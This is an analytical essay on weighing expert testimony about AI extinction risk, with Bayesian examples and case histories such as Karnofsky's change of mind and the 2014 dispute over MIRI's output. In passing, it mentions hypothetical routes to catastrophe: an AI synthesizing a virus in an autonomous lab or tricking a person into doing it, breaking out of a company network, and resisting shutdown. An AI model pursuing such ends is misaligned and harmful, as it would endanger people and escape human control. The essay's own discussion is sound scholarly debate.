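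How far LeCun's dissent should lower a listener's estimate depends on how much she trusts him compared with the other researchers. If she gives equal weight to his 0.01% and the surveyed researchers' median of 10%, the average is about 5%. To get below 1%, she would have to give LeCun's figure about 90% of the weight. A very confident denial lowers an average less than people expect, because even an estimate of zero, given equal weight, only halves the other figure. A very confident prediction of doom can dominate an average on its own, which is a good reason to demand more evidence of reliability from people with estimates near 100%.

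The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long disagreed with the AI companies, arguing that large language models are unreliable and won't lead to general intelligence by themselves. But in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he argued that unreliable AI in wide use is dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent. He is hard to assign to either side in a count of experts, because he is sceptical of these systems' capabilities but supports restraining them.

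Others object to the quality of the case. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. She is right that predictions of extinction contain few details anyone can check in advance. But confident reassurances about machines that don't exist yet are also hard to check, and being hard to test doesn't make a hypothesis improbable. Her objection is strongest against precise probability estimates, whether high or low.

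Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, questioned one proposed route to extinction, an engineered virus. He compared making one to building with Lego without instructions, and said a single wrong step in the sequence or temperature ruins the result. Nate Soares of MIRI suggested that an AI might synthesize organisms in an autonomous laboratory. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI employee, thought it might trick a person into doing the work. A listener should prefer Xing's opinion on the biology because he has training in both relevant fields. His doubts lower the probability of this route but have little bearing on others.

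### Borrowed opinions and financial interests

A letter with 1,250 signatures is weaker evidence than 1,250 independent judgments would be, because many signatories read the same books, work in the same few buildings and saw the same incidents in the news. A signature from someone who would have signed whether or not the claim was true adds no evidence, as in Goldman's example of Smith and Jones.

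In the model, the chance that alarm would spread even if the claim were false limits how strongly any number of endorsements can support it. If that chance is 0.1, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, because the chance of many endorsements if the claim is true can't exceed 1. If the chance is 0.3, as in the third row of the table, the limit is about 3.3. A critic who regards the warnings of 2026 as partly a fashion therefore has a valid objection, which lowers the listener's probability from 44% to 21%, still about twice her prior of 10%. To bring it back to 10%, the critic would have to argue that experts are equally likely to endorse the claim whether it is true or false, in which case the lack of endorsements in 2013 was not evidence against it either.

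Disbelief spreads in the same way. A student whose teachers consider AI risk silly will probably think so too, without having examined it. Many of the researchers who said nothing in 2013 may have inherited the same opinion rather than reached it independently.

An endorsement is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with a history of disagreeing. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He has spent years close to the same community, so his judgement isn't fully independent. But a listener who knew his earlier views would have expected this statement less than another warning from MIRI,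 so she should update her beliefs more on hearing it.

Money could bias the signatories in either direction. A company gains if the public believes its product is powerful enough to end the world, and it might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it loses if the public becomes frightened enough to stop it. In the earlier example of a possibly biased speaker, the likelihood ratio was 1.7 if the warning suited his interests and 9 if it went against them. If a listener can't tell which applies to an AI company's employee and thinks each equally likely, she should expect him to give the warning 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which raises her probability that the warning is true from 5% to 11%. She would reach 32% if she knew he was speaking against his interests, but the smaller increase is still a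 reason to take his warning into account.

What a signatory asks for can help a reader decide whether to trust them. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how fast AI capabilities advance and placing outsiders within AI companies, which would constrain the employers of some of the paper's authors. But some of their evidence that AI is already automating research comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves. A reader might reasonably trust the authors' motives more than those figures.

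### Which experts count

The 2013 critic thought that a lack of relevant expertise automatically disqualified a speaker. Muehlhauser asked who had credentials relevant to designing future general AI or forecasting technology over the long term. He also gave the example of Karnofsky, who later changed his mind about AI risk. Muehlhauser trusted him more than almost anyone on the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes, although Karnofsky had no degree, paper or award in the subject. The critic accepted that Karnofsky's other achievements made up for his missing degrees, but denied that this was true of Yudkowsky.

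In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. A standard example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then made strong claims about vitamin C and health. Ballantyne points out that many important questions are hybrids, which nobody can answer well with the evidence and methods of a single field. Nearly everyone trespasses on such questions, and the remedy is to be less confident or to work with people who know the other fields.

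AI catastrophe is a hybrid question of this kind. Machine-learning researchers and economists are the people to ask whether AI can automate its own improvement, while security engineers know more about whether a system could break out of a company's network. Assessing Xing's objection about viruses requires a biologist. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek wrote the September paper with computer scientists and others, which makes it better evidence than if only people who train neural networks had signed it. By the same standard, Yudkowsky is outside his expertise when he makes claims about how particular systems learn, as is a professor of computer vision who gives assurances about what goals a superintelligent machine would have.

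Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar 111 AI experts were with AI safety concepts. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

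If learning the concepts makes experts more worried, a survey of the whole field understates how worried informed researchers would be, and the opinion of an unworried professor who has never encountered the argument should deserve little weight. Alternatively, people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the vocabulary. Believers in astrology know more astrological terms than sceptics do, but that doesn't show that astronomers would change their minds if they studied star signs. A researcher could also have thought carefully about machines resisting shutdown without knowing AI safety writers' name for it.

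Field's survey can't separate these explanations because it compared people who had already chosen what to read. An experiment could separate them by teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of unconcerned researchers, giving the other half the best replies to those concepts, and asking everyone for a probability again some months later.

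## Case histories: whether minds change when credentials arrive

Some people say they reject the AI risk claim because its advocates lack credentials. If that is their reason, they should believe the claim more once people with credentials make it. A few critics said publicly what they wanted to see, and one of them later explained at length why he changed his mind.

### Yudkowsky's prediction

In his 2008 essay on true rejections, Yudkowsky predicted that a doctorate would gain him nothing. By a true rejection he meant whatever first caused someone's disbelief, which may not be the best reason they can give for it later. He thought the same critics would respond to a PhD by saying that lots of people have one and that he should come back with tenure at a major university. He added that people don't believe Harvard professors who say strange things either. He guessed that credentials begin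 to outweigh a stranger's first impression at around the level of a Nobel Prize, if they ever do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example was Eric Drexler, who proposed building things molecule by molecule. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a PhD. He spent six years writing up the details, earned a doctorate for them under Marvin Minsky, and published the book *Nanosystems*. Yudkowsky had not heard of any critic who then changed their mind.

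This is weak evidence, since Yudkowsky was reporting only what had reached him and named no critic. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, offered a simpler explanation for the lack of interest in the book. The commenter wrote that it shows certain structures are possible in computer models but doesn't address chemists' questions, such as how to synthesize them. If so, Drexler had supplied details but not the ones chemists needed, and Minsky's approval couldn't make up for that because he was an AI researcher.

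A commenter, apparently Robin Hanson since later comments address him by name, answered that many factors can feed into one estimate. He added that Yudkowsky should care far more about experts who could build on his work than about ordinary readers, who are rarely convinced of anything unusual.

Hanson's point also explains why an honest critic might still disbelieve a speaker who came back with a degree. In the invented figures used earlier, 90% of reliable people and 70% of unreliable people have one. A listener might start at 5% for the AI risk claim and at even odds that the speaker is reliable, with an r of 0.8 for reliable speakers and 0.1 for unreliable ones. She ends at about 8% if the speaker has no degree and about 13% if he has one. She gave the degree the weight it deserved, but she would say "I don't believe you" in both cases. Yudkowsky can therefore infer little from critics'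 continued disbelief about whether the degree was a pretext. He would have to ask them for their probabilities before and after the speaker got the degree.

How a speaker got the degree matters too. One commenter thought that if Yudkowsky earned a PhD to persuade people, it would not sway anyone who realized that was his reason. Another suggested that doctoral training might lead people to abandon ideas like his, in which case a belief that survived it would be stronger evidence. If such training leads 80% of believers to drop a false idea but only 20% to drop a true one, a graduate's continued belief gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the idea.

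Yudkowsky offered to write a thesis on decision theory if a university would grant him a degree for the thesis alone, and a reader replied that British and Australasian universities require no coursework. He never took the degree, so nobody learned how his critics would have reacted to it.

### What Karnofsky asked for

Holden Karnofsky's case is the best documented, because he published what might change his mind several years before he changed it. He met supporters of the Institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In the February 2011 interview, he told the Institute's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could end humanity. He doubted that their work would help, but he gave his own intuitions little weight because he knew so little about AI research. He therefore looked at the views of people who should have been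 better judges. The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did.

He wanted to see patents, publications, commercially viable innovations or stronger endorsements. He didn't think the mission required any of these, but he thought that if the staff had rare insight, they should have been able to turn it into something other people recognized, and that trying would have held them accountable to more than their own intuitions. He gave their existing publications little weight because they were in philosophy.

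The staff replied that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had abandoned a programming language called Flare after deciding that it solved the wrong problem. The staff also worried that publishing anything useful for building general AI would bring the danger closer. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software. Fear of helping others build AI would explain why a talented group had no patents, but an untalented group could give the same explanation. The missing patents are therefore weak evidence that the staff lacked talent, though the explanation gives no reason to assume they had hidden achievements.

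Karnofsky said a conversation with Jaan Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind, and they spoke that May. In GiveWell's published transcript, Karnofsky says he is struggling to evaluate a team with so few technical credentials or accomplishments. Tallinn, who had programmed for most of his life, vouched for the team's intelligence. He compared asking the team for commercial products to insisting that a cure for a terminal disease have some other use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and raised an objection unrelated to credentials. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

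The conversation didn't persuade Karnofsky. According to his summary, quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he and Tallinn differed mostly over philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and over how people would use AI, and less over computer science. If the dispute was mostly philosophical, the silence of computer scientists was weaker evidence than he took it to be.

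A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* put his own objections first. He thought that if the Institute built an extremely powerful AI, the probability of disaster would be above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the AI's goals. He also thought the Institute was ignoring a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out an answer and displays it, as Google Maps does with the best route, while an agent acts on its own conclusions. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI, and that nobody had argued properly for such a jump.

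He then turned to the organization, which had published little and had lost $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive supporters, but neither seemed to him to share the Institute's specific views. Clear public statements from them would have shifted his opinion "somewhat".

Karnofsky did not dismiss the AI risk claim. He gave a very powerful agent a 90% chance of ending in disaster, and he considered reducing threats to humanity's survival a promising cause for donors. The missing endorsements and accomplishments mainly supported his decision not to recommend the Institute.

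Some of the Institute's own sympathizers agreed with Karnofsky. One reader, commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post about the second half of his argument, found the criticisms so obvious that he had decided to give little weight to Karnofsky's opinion if it ever changed. That seems backwards, because a critic who states his objections in detail and later drops them provides stronger evidence than someone who agreed all along.

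### What changed his mind

By 2016, Karnofsky was arguing that work on AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for donors. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes his reasons, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives his full account. (Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organization that began as a project of GiveWell.) He wrote that he had once considered the lack of endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise "the most important data point" about the Institute. He had assumed that any important topic has a community of experts, and that since the experts on this one didn't support the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. His best guess was that they had noticed the difference between tools and agents, which his friends in technical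 fields often found intuitive.

In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that most of their colleagues had no interest in the Institute's concerns, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. By June 2014 he was guessing that the field's inactivity came from neglect rather than justified confidence.

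Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or attack it. But it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning that a powerful AI's goals might not match human values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

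In early 2015, the Future of Life Institute organized a conference in Puerto Rico. The reports he heard about it convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He didn't treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was too broad.

Karnofsky had therefore seen little new support from credentialed experts, and he names only one mainstream researcher who specifically agreed about the alignment problem. The larger change was that he stopped treating experts' silence as a judgment on the arguments. He concluded that no academic field specialized in AI risk, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI, whom he had earlier marked down for lacking expert support.

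Bostrom's credentials can't explain much of this directly, since he is a philosopher and Karnofsky had doubted in 2011 that philosophy papers were relevant. They may have helped indirectly by getting the book serious attention that the Institute's essays never had. The book's clearer writing could also have done that.

Other things changed in the same years. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, made agents look easier to build than tools, and that weakened Karnofsky's main objection on its merits. MIRI became better run. Karnofsky also grew closer to the effective altruism community and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He considered his social circle a relatively minor influence. A sceptic could reasonably give it more weight, though Karnofsky had known some of these people since 2007 and had disagreed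 with them for years.

### Whether his early inference was sound

Karnofsky's reasoning in 2012 was valid but relied on a premise he hadn't checked, that the experts had examined the argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that he saw an 80% chance that they had a strong rebuttal and a 20% chance that they had never looked. If he would have given the AI risk claim a 2% probability in the first case and 20% in the second, his overall estimate would have been 5.6%.

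*Superintelligence* tested the premise that researchers had a strong rebuttal. If they had one, there was perhaps a 10% chance that none would appear in response to such a prominent book. If they had never considered the subject, the chance was perhaps 70%. When no rebuttal appears, his probability that one exists falls from 80% to 36%. If the reports from Puerto Rico add a further likelihood ratio of one third, it falls to 16%, and his estimate of the risk rises to 17%. That estimate has tripled because he no longer counts the experts' silence against the claim, although none of them has endorsed it.

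Karnofsky could have run an easier test in 2011 by asking a dozen AI researchers whether they had heard the argument and what was wrong with it. The Institute's staff had also told him that Tallinn had searched for a rebuttal and found none. Tallinn wasn't an AI researcher, and his search may not have been very thorough, but it was direct evidence on the most important question, whether experts had a rebuttal. But the technical people Karnofsky knew did raise an objection, so his idea that experts had a rebuttal wasn't pure guesswork.

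Karnofsky also asked himself whether he should have changed his mind sooner, and easily could have. He didn't think so, because he had understood the arguments he rejected, people had pointed out possible fallacies to him, and new evidence was what changed his mind. He granted that others had informed themselves better with comparable effort. His account seems fair, and he reasoned soundly from the poor evidence he had, but he was slow to seek better evidence, some of which he could have had earlier by asking.

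He concluded that he should be less ready to treat missing endorsements as a sign that an argument is bad, and should spend more time investigating strange but important ideas. He still refused to bet on any of them without a thorough investigation. That condition matters because, for most strange ideas, the experts' silence probably is a sign that the argument is bad, as he first thought.

Karnofsky's case shows that complaints about credentials are not always a pretext, since he changed his view when he learned that the missing endorsements meant less than he had thought. But his case fits Yudkowsky's narrower prediction quite well. In the 2011 interview he asked for results and endorsements, not degrees, so he probably would not have been much more persuaded if Yudkowsky had had a PhD.

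### The 2014 dispute over what counts

Karnofsky had asked for accomplishments without saying exactly what would qualify. In 2014, Scott Alexander and a pseudonymous critic argued in public about what should count. Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years earlier, reported the exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI*. The critic had a PhD in physics, worked in machine learning, and objected to effective altruists giving MIRI money.

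Alexander's first piece of evidence was MIRI's influence. In about a decade, the idea of an intelligence explosion had gone from crackpottery to something public intellectuals took seriously. Russell and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spent three pages of their widely used AI textbook on the possibility that success in AI would end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky. MIRI's workshops had also produced some mathematics, including a proposed way around a famous limit on how a formal system can describe truth.

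The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in MIRI's whole existence, and said that most students who finish a physics doctorate publish that many papers on their own in about half the time. Hardly anyone apart from MIRI and Bostrom's institute cited the papers. The critic's own most cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed journal papers combined. In reply to the point about famous supporters, the critic noted that BlackLight Power had raised nearly $100 million to get energy from water, a scheme the critic considered crackpot science.

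Alexander replied that MIRI had been mainly an outreach organization until 2013 and had only recently turned to mathematics. He said that no journal existed for research on intelligence explosions, and that researchers in small fields always cite work from within the field. He gave the example of his own work on a psychiatric questionnaire, where three or four teams wrote most of the papers. He also listed three MIRI researchers with doctorates in mathematics or computer science. The critic was unimpressed by affiliations and said the best thing Russell could do for MIRI was to publish a well-received technical result with Yudkowsky.

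Asking for citations did not change the critic's standard, though it can look like the retreat Yudkowsky had predicted, with each answer producing a harder demand. The purpose of outreach was to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, and citations measure whether they are doing so, while famous names don't. Anyone can look up citations, and the critic said why they matter. Alexander passed on an opposing argument from some rationalists in New York, who thought that anyone who still ignored MIRI was probably a committed sceptic using the lack of citations as an excuse.

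The critic had the better case on tested technical work. The result about truth hadn't been through peer review, and a research mathematician commented that a "surprising and sad number" of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document, so writing a proof up is part of testing it. Alexander had the better case on influence, because a campaign to draw attention to a danger has achieved something when people notice the danger.

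Neither kind of success is strong evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because an unproductive institute can be right about a danger and a good publicist can spread a false alarm. The low citation count would be evidence against the claim only if AI researchers had read the papers and judged them weak. At about the same time, Karnofsky was finding that most AI researchers had never considered the subject. The endorsement in the textbook is more useful evidence, since Russell and Norvig could judge the argument and had nothing obvious to gain from including it. Alexander wrote that the exchange had done little to change his opinion of MIRI.

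### After Hinton and Bengio

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a warning about extinction from AI. Anyone who had discounted the risk because such experts weren't warning about it now had a reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

The critic in the 2013 LessWrong thread had already given a different reason for his disbelief: he saw no sound reasoning behind the claim. His case fits Yudkowsky's account of a true rejection best of those here, although he volunteered the deeper reason himself. A person can also hold both objections honestly. The critic should still raise his estimate somewhat in response to the endorsements, even if the arguments looked as weak to him as before.

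The best-known critics of recent years mostly reject arguments about AI risk for reasons other than the speaker's credentials. Yann LeCun argues that engineers can keep AI under control, Gary Marcus doubts the abilities of language models, and Heidy Khlaaf objects that the predictions are untestable, which applies to Hinton as much as to Yudkowsky. A famous researcher's signature on a warning doesn't answer any of these stated objections.

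On Lewis's view of disagreement between equals, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio should all move towards each other's positions. LeCun's estimate of the risk from AI, under 0.01%, is hard to reconcile with that unless he thinks his two colleagues have made a mistake that he can identify. Marcus backed a pause in 2023 but kept his doubts about the technology.

Paul Christiano's change of mind also had little to do with credentials. In a statement the critic quoted in the 2014 exchange, he said he strongly disagreed with views behind many of MIRI's activities. He thought a sudden, unforeseen leap to superhuman AI was very unlikely, and he didn't expect MIRI to handle the technical problems much better than future mainstream AI researchers would. He disagreed about how AI would develop, and a letter signed by famous people could not have settled that. In 2026 he warned of a possible loss of control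 in the very near term, which is a bigger change from his earlier statements than LeCun or Marcus has made from theirs.

The arguments over Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book are another sign of how far the subject had moved. In 2012, critics had argued that Yudkowsky knew too little for his warnings to count. He still had no degree in 2025, but Bentham's Bulldog complained that he and Soares were overconfident, not that they were unqualified. The commenter who counted the book's weakness against its thesis took Yudkowsky to be the foremost expert, and so treated his failure to convince as evidence that the thesis was wrong.

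### Who leaves a record

These cases are unrepresentative of the people who doubted the AI risk claim. Karnofsky published his reasoning because GiveWell emphasized transparency and donors kept asking about the Institute. Most people who dismissed the claim in 2010 never wrote down why, and those who later changed their minds had little reason to announce it.

People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it. Suppose that 1,000 people had rejected the claim because it lacked expert support, and that 50 of them changed their minds when the support came. If a fifth of those 50 published an account, and one in a hundred of the other 950 did, a reader would find ten accounts from people who changed their minds and nine or ten from people who didn't. She might conclude that credentials change about half of such minds, when they changed one in twenty. Yudkowsky's selection could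 err in the other direction, because critics keep telling him to get a PhD, and so he hears from the people who stay unconvinced.

People also tend to make their old beliefs tidier when they explain them from memory. Karnofsky's account is more trustworthy than most because the notes from 2011 and the essay from 2012 still exist. They confirm that he asked for endorsements and accomplishments well before he had any reason to make his later change of mind look consistent. They can't show which of the changes between 2012 and 2015 persuaded him, because the book, the conference, the new friends and the progress in machine learning all came within about three years.
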